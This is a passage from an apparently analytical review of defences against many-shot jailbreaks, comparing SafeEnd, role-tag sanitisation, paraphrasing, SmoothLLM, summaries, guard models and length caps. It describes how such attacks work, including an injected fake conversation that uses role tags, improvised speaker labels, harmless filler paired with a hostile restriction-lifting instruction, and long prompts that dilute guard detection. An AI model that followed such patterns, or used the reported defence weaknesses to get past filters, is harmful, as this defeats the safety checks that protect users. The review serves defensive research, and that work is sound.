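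*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023), which Chen and colleagues cite as support, concludes that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis". Standard gradient descent averages over all its examples, so their order makes no difference, but in-context learning is sensitive to order. When Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in a prompt for LLaMA 7B, the outputs varied much more than when they fine-tuned the model on the same examples in different orders, even with training methods that can depend on order. A sum of shifts is also the same in any order, so SafeEnd's theory does not predict its most striking result, the drop from 58.0% to 4.2% when the refusal moves from the start to the end. The mixture model of Wei and colleagues doesn't predict this drop either, since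 it only counts examples.

A simpler explanation is that the model may give extra weight to the most recent example of the assistant's behaviour. Results from ordinary tasks complicate this idea. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same five examples around in prompts for ten open models. The examples usually helped most at the start of the prompt. Placing them after the question changed over 30% of the answers in question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. There were exceptions, including Llama 3 70B, which did far better on school mathematics with the examples at the end. So a late example can have a strong effect without teaching the model anything, and some of SafeEnd's success might come from disrupting the attacker's pattern. But general disruption should also have harmed performance on ordinary tasks, where Chen and colleagues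 found little change.

Two more tests would help separate these explanations. One is to append a harmless question with a normal answer. If that also stopped the attack, the effect would not depend on the refusal itself. The other is to put the refusal between the attacker's last example and the real request, a position that Chen and colleagues did not try. There it could influence the request's representation, so their theory implies that it should work well. If it worked badly, the refusal's position after the request must matter.

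### What the model answers, and the unexplained zeros

SafeEnd puts a question about security checks, already answered, after the user's own unanswered question. Chen and colleagues don't explain how the model gets back to the user's question, though near-normal scores on ordinary tasks suggest that the models usually did answer it. The exact format is also unclear. Their appendix prints the added pair as a user message and an assistant message, but elsewhere they describe appending a sample "to the query", which could mean plain text inside the user's message. A model might treat these two formats quite differently, and the first would not work on newer Claude models, which reject a final assistant message. Chen and colleagues have released code, and a developer who wants to use SafeEnd should check the format there before relying on the published figures.

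The missing detail also affects the results on multi-turn attacks, which lead the model towards harmful content over several messages. Chen and colleagues tested two of these, Crescendo and X-Teaming, on four models and two sets of requests, giving sixteen combinations. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 36.4% and 100% of the time. With SafeEnd, the success rate was 0.0% in all sixteen combinations.

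SafeEnd's sixteen perfect scores in the multi-turn tests are suspicious, particularly since the theory concerns many-shot attacks, which SafeEnd never fully stopped. In all sixteen tests against the two many-shot attacks, the measured success rate was between 3.5% and 4.9%, even though the undefended rates ranged from about 10% to 96%. A judge that wrongly marked about 4% of refusals as harmful would explain the narrow range, but the same error should then have appeared in the multi-turn tests.

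The zeros could mean that the defence worked. Multi-turn attacks build on the model's earlier answers, so a refusal partway through could stop the whole conversation. But the model might also have answered the appended security question instead of the attacker's message, and the judge would then have found nothing harmful and recorded a success for the defence. Chen and colleagues don't explain the zeros. Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably show which explanation is right.

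Chen and colleagues did not test SafeEnd against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed by someone who knows about the appended refusal. Crescendo and X-Teaming adjust to the model's replies, but neither was built to get around SafeEnd, and the paper leaves "more adaptive adversaries" to future work. Wei and colleagues ran such a test on the In-Context Defence. Two refusals cut the success rate only from 95% to 75% when the attacker could optimise the string of characters on Vicuna itself with the refusals in place, compared with a fall from 60% to 4% for strings prepared on other models.

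## What is gained by stripping role tags or rewriting the text?

Warnings and refusals leave the attacker's text unchanged, while other defences alter it. Input sanitisation alters it the least, removing only the role tags so that a conversation typed into a message no longer looks like a real one.

### A false conversation before and after

Suppose a user wants a travel company's chatbot to talk like a pirate, and sends it one message containing a fake conversation. The user first asks for the capital of France, then writes the special marker that opens an assistant turn, followed by the answer "Arr, that be Paris." The user then writes the marker that opens a user turn and asks about the capital of Spain.

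If the software passes this on unchanged, the model receives much the same tokens as it would after a real exchange in which it had answered like a pirate, and it may well answer that way again. With sanitisation, the software deletes the user's markers before adding its own. The model then receives a single user message: "What is the capital of France? Arr, that be Paris. What is the capital of Spain?" The message still contains the example but no longer labels the pirate's line as the model's own.

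Stripping role tags protects only against tags hidden inside a message. It doesn't stop a developer from submitting invented assistant turns through an API, because the API puts genuine tags around them. Users can also make up new tags, such as "Customer" and "Agent", and no list of forbidden tags could cover them all.

### The test on Llama 3.1

Ackerman and Panickssery assumed that attackers would replace the genuine role tags with improvised ones. For their sanitised condition, they drew these replacements at random from a set of plausible labels. They did not test text with no labels, which would presumably make a weaker attack.

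They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with examples from four datasets. Three contained harmful questions with compliant answers. The fourth, built from data that Anil and colleagues had used, contained ordinary questions with insulting answers. They tested 100 final questions per dataset, each preceded by up to 48 examples, or up to 28 in the third dataset. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether the answers were appropriate. The table gives the percentage of appropriate answers to the longest attacks, with a range where the judges differed.

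| Dataset | Original model, genuine tags | Original model, improvised tags | Fine-tuned model, genuine tags | Fine-tuned model, improvised tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

On harmful questions, removing the genuine tags stopped nearly every attack at these lengths. It did much less against insults, where the judges also disagreed widely about the same answers. With only four examples, it gave no clear protection, since 58% of answers were appropriate with genuine tags and 49–60% with improvised ones.

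A likely reason for the difference is that a harmful question gives the model something to refuse once the pattern weakens. The questions in the insults dataset are harmless, so only the examples determine whether the answer is rude.

### What the fine-tuning added

Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. Half of these attacks used genuine tags and half used improvised ones. The rest of the conversations were ordinary ones and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. The attacks came only from the first harmful dataset and the insults, yet the training worked about as well on the other two datasets.

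After this training, sanitisation made little difference to the judges' verdicts on the model's answers. It made inappropriate answers less probable on three of the four datasets, but the verdicts were already too close to 100% for this change to show.

The training had few side effects. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and did just as well on a test of learning from examples. But in long ordinary conversations, both judges more often preferred the original model's replies, apparently because of a change in style. Developers of open models can't control the software other people use to run them, so the training may be more useful than sanitisation for those models.

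### Did the slope really change?

Ackerman and Panickssery say that sanitisation also flattened the slope of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) curve. That would be more valuable than a good result at 48 shots, but it conflicts with Anil and colleagues' earlier finding that changing the format shifts the intercept and hardly affects the slope. Those tests, on the insults data, included swapping the user and assistant tags and translating the dialogues into another language.

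The new formats even seemed to strengthen the attack, possibly because safety training had not covered them. Anil and colleagues concluded that an attacker could still succeed without the usual tags if the prompt was long enough.

The two studies disagree less than this suggests. On insults, the one kind of data both teams tested, both found that changing the format left the slope the same. In Ackerman and Panickssery's detailed results, the slope was −0.013 with both genuine and improvised tags, and only the height of the curve changed. The studies differ on whether the new format helped the defender or the attacker.

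The slope became flatter on the three harmful datasets. On the first, however, it was still clearly negative (−0.022), so more examples would have continued to make a harmful answer more likely, even though 99% of answers to the sanitised attack were appropriate.

Ackerman and Panickssery give a reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over to larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model may resist improvised tags partly because it fails to interpret them. A more capable model could recognise "Customer" and "Agent" as two speakers and follow the pattern. The researchers therefore expected fine-tuning's advantage over sanitisation to grow with model size. This would fit the results on Claude 2.0, but the researchers did not test a larger model.

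They explain the flatter slope after fine-tuning differently. Their training data included attacks with improvised tags, and they say the protection did not extend beyond the training set without these attacks.

Attack length is another possible explanation. Anil and colleagues tested attacks up to three times as long as those they trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults, and tested no more than 48. Their flat slope shows that the training worked over that range, but provides little evidence about longer attacks.

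The researchers estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to give harmful answers on the first harmful dataset at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They found this reassuring because it was four times the 8,192-token context window they gave for the model. But Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of about 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit easily. The estimate is also rough, since it extends a line fitted to at most 48 shots.

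### A model can recognise a speaker without tags

More recent work helps explain why removing tags may not be enough. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the signals inside a model that indicate who is speaking. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags in turn, including those for the user, the assistant and the model's private reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

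Ye and colleagues applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, it gave the reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed every tag, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags, which should have marked all of it as the user's words. They report similar results for the other roles.

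A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers put user text inside the tags meant for the output of software tools. The classifier still assigned a 76% to 88% probability that it was user text.

Ye and colleagues did not measure many-shot attacks this way, but their results suggest that if the invented answers are written like an assistant's, a capable model may still represent them as an assistant's words after sanitisation removes the tags. Plain statements about who was speaking also influenced the classifier's reading, which could help improvised labels work.

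That makes the near-perfect results on Llama's harmful questions more surprising. The layout of the prompt may have contributed, along with the model's size. In a sanitised attack, the false answers follow improvised labels, while the model's own answer follows a real assistant tag. The last step therefore looks different from the earlier ones, which might weaken the pattern.

A more direct defence would be to mark each token inside the model according to who wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery tried this by adding a distinctive signal to the model's internal representation of the user's or assistant's text. The signal was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted normal use of the context. Training the model with the signals in place worked no better than fine-tuning alone.

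### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Some defences also rewrite the text. Researchers developed several of these to counter attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a request. The string usually looks like gibberish and depends on an exact sequence of tokens.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two ways of breaking up such strings. The first was to have ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt before it reached the target model. The paraphrase usually kept the request and dropped the gibberish. This cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna 7B and from 96% to 33% on another open model, Guanaco 7B. Both reduced rates were close to those for the same requests without an attack.

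On Alpaca 7B, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%. Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack, so it had little ability to refuse that paraphrasing could restore. Some of the small improvement came from ChatGPT, which occasionally refused to paraphrase a request and returned its refusal instead.

The second method, retokenisation, keeps every letter but changes how the software divides the text into tokens. A tokeniser normally builds common words by merging smaller pieces. Jain and colleagues randomly skipped some of these merges, so a word like "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing" instead of as one token. Skipping 40% of the merges lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not help on a third model, Falcon.

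Retokenisation can also weaken the model's safety training. Vicuna answered 6% of plain harmful requests when they were tokenised normally and 11% when they were retokenised, perhaps because it had learned to refuse requests in their usual tokenisation. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that retokenisation reduced attack success more on some small models, but also impaired their understanding of prompts.

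Neither method has an obvious way to stop a many-shot attack. An accurate paraphrase of 200 harmful exchanges would still contain 200 harmful exchanges, and broken tokens spell the same words. The translation test by Anil and colleagues, which replaced the words of the dialogues but kept their meaning, is the closest to a direct test of paraphrasing. The slope barely changed. Their examples did not have to share a subject with the final request, as long as they covered a wide enough range of other subjects.

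Paraphrasing is also hard to apply to long attacks. Jain and colleagues limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which is shorter than many single examples in a long attack. A full rewrite of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0 would run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a short one would be a summary, which is a different defence. Jain and colleagues also suspected that paraphrasing would do more harm to ordinary prompts that rely on in-context learning.

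### SmoothLLM: altered copies and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of the prompt and randomly alters a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are, the system returns one of the harmful answers, chosen at random. Otherwise it returns one of the safe ones.

The method works well when small changes to the prompt break the attack. Optimised strings succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, but SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% with eight or more copies of the prompt and one type of alteration. Against an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in readable language, SmoothLLM cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

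The mathematics of the vote shows why fragility matters so much. Let α be the probability that altering a single copy stops the attack, and N the number of copies. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the defence works with probability:

P(attack blocked) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 to N

Here t is the number of copies with a safe answer, and C(N, t) counts the ways to choose them. With ten copies, the vote blocks the attack more than 99% of the time if α is 80%. If α is 20%, the vote blocks it only about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps when an alteration usually works, but makes it fail more often when it usually doesn't.

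Many-shot attacks probably belong to the second group. Changing one character in ten causes many spelling mistakes but leaves most of the questions and answers readable. No single example matters much, so the attack can still work when many of them are badly damaged. If a defence destroyed half of the examples, the attack would be about as strong as one with half as many, and the attacker could compensate by doubling the number of examples, as long as they fitted in the context window.

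In the available test, which used Llama 3.1 8B, *PANDAS* (2025) found that retokenisation failed against many-shot attacks and that SmoothLLM helped less as the number of examples grew.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) later argued that random character-level changes damage ordinary prompts too much for the protection they give, and proposed changes that preserve meaning instead. These do less harm to ordinary prompts, but a defence against many-shot jailbreaks has to remove the meaning of the examples.

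### Summaries

Summarizing the prompt could remove the repetition. If another model reduced 200 exchanges and a final question to one sentence stating what the user wants, the target model would receive a plain harmful request, which safety-trained models usually refuse.

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) tested a defence of this kind against persuasive requests and standard jailbreak templates. A model summarised each prompt, and only the summary reached the target model. In one version, the summariser had instructions to remove persuasive context and keep the original intent. This version stopped all 77 templates when the researchers combined them with 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to Claude models.

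There seems to be no published test of such a summary on many-shot prompts. The result on templates is encouraging because templates also surround a request with text that the summariser can discard. But the summariser is a language model too and has to read the entire attack, so the examples might lead it to carry out the final request instead of summarising it.

Muhaimin and Mastorakis (2025), in *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves*, describe a "filtering and summarization system" that summarises research papers about attacks rather than the user's prompt. When a filter flags a prompt, the model receives the summary as background. The user's text isn't shortened, so any examples in it would remain, which makes the system closer to a long warning than to a rewriting defence. It raised Llama 3 70B's refusal rate from 4% to 17% in tests that included encoded and manipulative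 prompts, but Muhaimin and Mastorakis report no many-shot test.

Shortening a conversation doesn't necessarily make it safe. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), earlier researchers condensed multi-message jailbreaks into single prompts that still worked. Those researchers were trying to preserve the attack, whereas a defender would use a summariser to remove it. A developer would still need to check that the summary had dropped the pattern of compliance.

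## Can a filter stop a long attack before the model reads it?

An input filter only decides whether to let a prompt through, which is simpler than rewriting the prompt to remove an attack while keeping the user's legitimate request. A many-shot attack consists mostly of harmful answers in plain language, which may make it easy to spot, but detection depends on what the filter measures and how much of the prompt it can process.

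### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The filter runs a model over the prompt, averages the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over all N tokens and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen limit. This works against optimised strings of characters because they are gibberish, which has a very high perplexity.

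A many-shot attack contains ordinary questions and fluent answers, so its perplexity score is ordinary too. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that jailbreaks in fluent text can get past perplexity filters. Longer attacks are probably harder to catch, because models tend to predict text better when they have more context, so an attack's perplexity should fall as similar examples accumulate.

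Averaging perplexity over a long prompt can hide even gibberish. If a 60,000-token prompt contains 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 and the rest is prose with a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt scores 10.02. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the gibberish, but every stretch of a many-shot attack would still look normal.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It responds to meaning, so it can flag harmful text even when the text is fluent. Peng and colleagues put Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard, in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The unaltered many-shot attack never got past it, so they had to change the attack before they could use it in their benchmark. However, a guard model can be misled by its input because it is itself a language model.

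Llama Guard 2 could process only 8,192 tokens, so the software cut the middle out of longer prompts and the guard classified the two ends. Cutting the middle matters little in a many-shot attack, because any few thousand tokens contain plenty of harmful answers. But the perfect score therefore doesn't show that a guard can handle a long text in full.

*Rapid Response* mainly examines how quickly a defender can adapt to a new attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender had seen one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, including the altered many-shot attack. Another model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each kind, and the researchers fine-tuned the guard on them. Averaged over the target models, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of modified versions, such as many-shot attacks with more shots, by 93.6%.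 They set the guard's threshold so that the system would refuse about as often as before.

The same benchmark also included a form of prompt modification. A model wrote short reminders about the target model's principles, and the system added the best-matching one to the end of each prompt. Without generated variations to learn from, this defence did better than the fine-tuned guard. But it hardly improved with more data, while the average attack success rate against the guard fell from 12% to about 1.3%. These averages cover all six kinds of attack, so they are only indirect evidence about many-shot prompts.

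### Guards miss more in longer texts

Newer guards can read much longer inputs, but most of their training and testing has been on short ones. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 250 to 32,000 words. It tested 15 guards, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. On average, the guards caught 76% of harmful texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. The most robust, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, dropped from 84% to 69%, and ShieldGemma dropped from 41% to zero.

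Most of this loss came from dilution. When the researchers filled the prompt with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. A guard classifies a prompt using a weighted mix of information from all its tokens, and the weights add up to one. In the six guards whose internals the researchers examined, the harmful passage's share of the weight fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value as the neutral text grew.

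Dilution should matter less in a many-shot attack, because the attack is harmful from beginning to end. Chen, Wu and Hu tested the same six guards on 320 such attacks, averaging about 26,000 words. The guards caught 74% of them on average, but the rate fell from 93% for the shortest attacks to 39% for the longest. Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, caught all 320 and PolyGuard missed only one. The other four must have caught only about one in ten of the longest attacks, on average, to bring the overall rate for those down to 39%.

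One of the four, YuFeng-XGuard, caught only 11% of attacks overall. In 88% of cases it gave no valid verdict because it followed the pattern of the examples in the prompt. Blocking every prompt that got no valid verdict would have stopped those attacks, but some guards also fail this way on long harmless texts. WildGuard gave no valid verdict on 40% of the 32,000-word inputs in the Wikipedia test.

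Some guards avoid running a separate model by using the internal states of the model they protect. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied one that stores these states for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts, then scores a new prompt by comparing it with the most similar stored ones. The probability that a random harmful prompt got a higher risk score than a random harmless one was 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for those over 1,000, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

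The stored prompts were all short, and a model's internal states shift as its input gets longer, so long prompts matched neither group well. Adding longer stored prompts raised the figure to 0.722, and taking a reading every 256 tokens raised it to 0.828. None of the prompts was longer than about 6,500 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

Another component of the same guard compared texts by their general meaning and read only the first 256 tokens. It performed much better on the long harmful prompts, because their subject was recognisable from any part. Reading only the start would also work on a standard many-shot attack, but it would fail on a long harmless document with a harmful request at the end.

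### Reading in pieces, and the false alarms that follow

If a guard works well on short texts, a developer can split a long prompt into pieces, have the guard judge each one separately, and flag the whole prompt if any piece looks unsafe. In the *LongGuard* tests, all six guards caught every many-shot attack when given pieces of 64 to 512 words. Four of them had missed nearly all the longest attacks before splitting. Splitting helped less when harmful instructions sat inside long harmless text, raising average detection from 65% to 81%.

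Splitting a prompt into pieces that don't overlap can cut a harmful passage in two, so that each half looks harmless. Overlapping pieces would make this less likely but would give the guard more text to read. Even without overlap, reading in pieces takes more computation. In *LongGuard*, the system read the whole prompt first and then usually the pieces, and on the longest inputs it processed nearly three times as many tokens as a single reading would.

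The bigger problem is that every piece is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces and a document has 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

A prompt of a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or nearly 1,500 pieces of 512 words. At the same error rate, a harmless prompt of that length would set off the guard about 77% of the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster, since a medical textbook may contain many suspicious passages and a cookery book none. The guard therefore flags a smaller share of harmless documents, but some kinds of document become almost unusable.

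Chen, Wu and Hu measured this effect. With pieces of 64 words, the guards wrongly flagged 22% of harmless texts when there were 4 pieces and 75% when there were 512. If errors were independent, that growth would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% for each extra piece. Larger pieces lowered the rate, from 75% to 35% with 512-word pieces.

These rates don't transfer directly to ordinary use. The harmless passages came from safety benchmarks, which deliberately include many that look dangerous, so the rates were high to begin with. On the other hand, the researchers had already used several guards to remove suspicious passages from the Wikipedia filler, whereas an ordinary long document hasn't been screened this way.

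When attacks are rare, even a guard with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, and a guard catches every attack but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. It will flag about 500 harmless prompts for each attack. At the 9.5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, it would flag about 9,500.

A false-positive rate of 0.5% would be good by public benchmark standards. The smaller of the two guards in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven benchmarks and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases, so a guard should do better there. Still, these error rates are a good reason to respond to a flag with something milder than a block, such as adding a warning to the prompt.

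### Judging the final request alone

A guard could also ignore the examples and check only the last question. Even in a long attack, that question is usually short and openly harmful, like the text guards are trained on.

The closest evidence is another experiment in *LongGuard*. Six guards caught 48% of harmful passages when given full texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words. When the researchers removed all the surrounding text, the guards caught 70%. With an equal amount of random filler instead, the rate was 24%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful part is kept. The 70% is also a best case, because the researchers knew where the harmful passage was.

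A filter in real use has to find the request itself. This is easy when the request arrives as a separate message, but harder when a user pastes it into the same message as an imitation dialogue. Some requests are also unclear without their context. For example, "Now do the same for the second one" could refer to a recipe or a weapon.

Checking the end of the prompt as well as the whole makes more sense, because a guard that reads everything can't be relied on to detect harmful text at the end. When the harmful text was a user's request at the end of the Wikipedia filler, average detection fell from 55% at 16,000 words to 31% at 32,000.

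### When the long text is harmless

The case for checking the request separately is stronger if the rest of the prompt contains nothing harmful. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what kinds of text make a long attack work. They filled prompts with up to 128,000 tokens and ended each with one of 50 clearly harmful requests, chosen because models refused them when asked directly. The main tests covered six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran every test with the examples in five random orders, and GPT-4o judged the answers with about 96% accuracy.

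Total length mattered more than the number of examples. At 128,000 tokens, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 88% of the time with 128 long examples, 85% with 512 shorter ones and 80% with 2,048 very short ones.

The researchers then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, essays, or placeholder Latin text. The table gives the attack success rates for the two models most vulnerable to the longest harmful prompts. On the other four models, those prompts succeeded at most 14% of the time.

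| Text before the request | Llama 3.1 70B, about 4,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, about 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5 7B, about 4,000 tokens | Qwen2.5 7B, about 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 0.0% | 84.8% | 4.2% | 86.6% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 57.0% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 70.8% |
| Dummy text as questions and answers | 57.5% | 76.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Dummy text as prose | 48.0% | 95.3% | 4.0% | 18.4% |
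| Essays | 86.0% | 14.7% | 2.0% | 67.6% |

In the table, harmless or meaningless text often worked as well as harmful examples, and on Llama at 4,000 tokens it worked far better. But the kind of text still made a large difference, and more text didn't always help the attacker. Essays became much less effective on Llama as they got longer. These results support a weaker claim than Kim and colleagues' conclusion that context length is the main factor and content matters little.

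Safety training may explain why harmful examples worked so poorly as an attack at 4,000 tokens. Before its instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, but afterwards it was more vulnerable to the harmless ones. Training seems to have taught the model to resist the familiar attack with harmful examples, but not to resist a harmful request that follows harmless text equally well.

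The study's results also differ from those of Anil and colleagues, who found that examples on a wide range of subjects made a stronger attack. In the newer tests, examples on a single subject generally did about as well as a mixture. On Llama 3.1 70B at full length, four of the six single-subject sets did better than the mixed set. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples could explain the difference, since they used public datasets and Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. The comparison between single-subject and mixed sets isn't exact, because the single-subject sets contained nearly twice as many examples in the same space. Until someone settles the question, it would be risky to rely on a filter that looks for an unusual mix of harmful subjects.

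### Does this defeat content filters?

Kim and colleagues didn't test an input filter, although they argue that their results reveal "fundamental limitations of input-based safety filters". They left out most commercial models because built-in safety filters would have interfered with the experiments, which suggests that those filters have some effect.

Every prompt used for the table also opened with a hostile instruction telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied, and ended with a harmful request. A filter therefore had two things to find, even when everything in between was dummy text. The researchers also tested an ordinary, friendly instruction, but only with harmful examples, so the study doesn't show that harmless filler can defeat these models without a hostile instruction.

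The results are a problem for a filter that looks only for harmful examples, but much less of a problem for one that checks the opening instruction and the final request separately. A guard that reads the whole prompt at once falls between the two, because the *LongGuard* tests found the steepest decline when a short harmful request was surrounded by a mass of innocent text.

### A cap on length

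A length cap doesn't depend on judging content, so harmless filler can't get a long prompt past it. In the tests with the friendly instruction, harmful examples succeeded at most 10% of the time on any of the six models up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, the rate jumped to 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 78% on Llama 3.1 70B, while two smaller Llama models still refused everything. A cap of 64,000 tokens would have prevented nearly all the damage in that experiment and left room for about 160 pages of text.

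That limit may not suit other models. The jump came close to the maximum length these models support, so it could have been caused by a nearly full context window rather than the number of tokens. A model with a million-token window might behave differently at 128,000. Older models could also fail much sooner. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 18% of deception requests after 32 shots, or about 11,000 tokens at that study's average length per shot. A filter would have needed a cap of about 2,700 tokens, or seven pages, to hold the attack to 8 shots, where it almost never worked.

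A length cap does not help when the attacker also uses a second technique. Combined with the hostile instruction, a single harmful example of about 250 tokens succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen2.5 14B. No usable cap would block a prompt that short, but its length is well within the range where guard models work best.

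## Do the defences hold against longer prompts and attackers who adapt?

A defence that does well in a published experiment can still fail if an attacker sends more text of the same kind, or learns which defence is in place and changes the attack to get around it. Sending more text takes no skill, only a model with a larger context window. A defence could easily withstand one of these approaches and not the other. For example, a closing warning might work at any prompt length but fail against an attack written with it in mind, while a guard model that detects reworded attacks might still miss one in a very long prompt. For the defences covered so far, researchers have measured the effect of length more often than the effect of adaptation.

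### Five kinds of defence at up to 128 shots

*PANDAS* has the widest comparison, testing many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with various defences in place. It used 50 AdvBench requests, allowed three attempts at each, and counted a request as answered if any attempt worked.

The published results report attack success in two sets of columns that are easy to confuse. One set is based on whether Llama Guard 3, a safety model, classified each answer as harmful, while the other counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table below gives the success rates based on Llama Guard 3 for an ordinary many-shot attack and a strengthened version.

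| Defence | Ordinary, 8 shots | Ordinary, 64 shots | Ordinary, 128 shots | Strengthened, 8 shots | Strengthened, 64 shots | Strengthened, 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 48% | 42% | 18% | 74% | 62% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 48% | 42% | 18% | 74% | 62% |
| Self-reminder | 0% | 42% | 44% | 4% | 72% | 70% |
| In-Context Defence, original refusals | 2% | 48% | 46% | 6% | 72% | 60% |
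| In-Context Defence, new refusals | 10% | 52% | 48% | 32% | 78% | 70% |
| Retokenisation | 6% | 52% | 52% | 18% | 74% | 78% |
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 38% | 42% | 0% | 78% | 70% |

Each request counts for two percentage points, so most of the small differences could be chance. Even so, none of the defences helped much at 64 or 128 shots. The largest reduction was SmoothLLM's at 64 shots, from 24 successful requests to 19, and it disappeared at 128 shots.

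*PANDAS* concludes that self-reminders and SmoothLLM become less effective as the number of shots increases. Results from the ordinary attack are weak evidence for this, because at 8 shots it succeeded on only one request even without a defence. In a review of jailbreak research, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence should be judged by how much it adds to the model's own safety training, and at 8 shots these defences could add almost nothing.

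The strengthened attack is a better test. At 8 shots it succeeded on nine requests without a defence, two with the self-reminder and none with SmoothLLM. At 128 shots it succeeded on 31 requests without a defence and 35 with either defence. This supports the conclusion that the defences become less effective as prompts get longer. The researchers also say that the self-reminder made the 128-shot attacks more successful, but it added only one successful request for the ordinary attack and four for the strengthened one, which is too few to be sure that the self-reminder was the cause.

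The researchers describe their self-reminder as a system prompt, which would normally come before all of the attacker's examples. The Cautionary Warning Defence also adds a line after the final question, and that position made a very large difference, at least for refusals. The self-reminder's failure is therefore only weak evidence about a defence that puts warnings in both positions.

For the In-Context Defence, the researchers tried the refusals from the original paper and others drawn from their own data. The original refusals made little difference at 64 and 128 shots. With the new ones, the attack succeeded on two to seven more requests in each of the six comparisons. The main difference the researchers mention is that the original harmful example was worded as an instruction and theirs as a question. Chance may explain part of the increase, but a developer who writes new refusals shouldn't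 assume that they can do no harm.

The results for retokenisation depend heavily on which column is used. At 8 shots, the safety model judged that the ordinary attack had succeeded on 6% of requests, but the search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%. The researchers noticed that the attacked model had begun to imitate the broken-up text, so its refusals probably no longer matched the listed phrases. The safety model's verdicts don't support the researchers' claim that retokenisation weakened the attacks at 8 shots, since the ordinary attack's success rate rose from 2% to 6% and the strengthened attack's stayed at 18%.

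### A longer attack was not always a stronger one

Without a defence, the ordinary attack's success rate fell from 48% at 64 shots to 42% at 128. This probably wasn't just noise from a small sample, because success rates also fell on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, from 45.0% to 41.9% for the ordinary attack and from 74.2% to 57.7% for the strengthened one.

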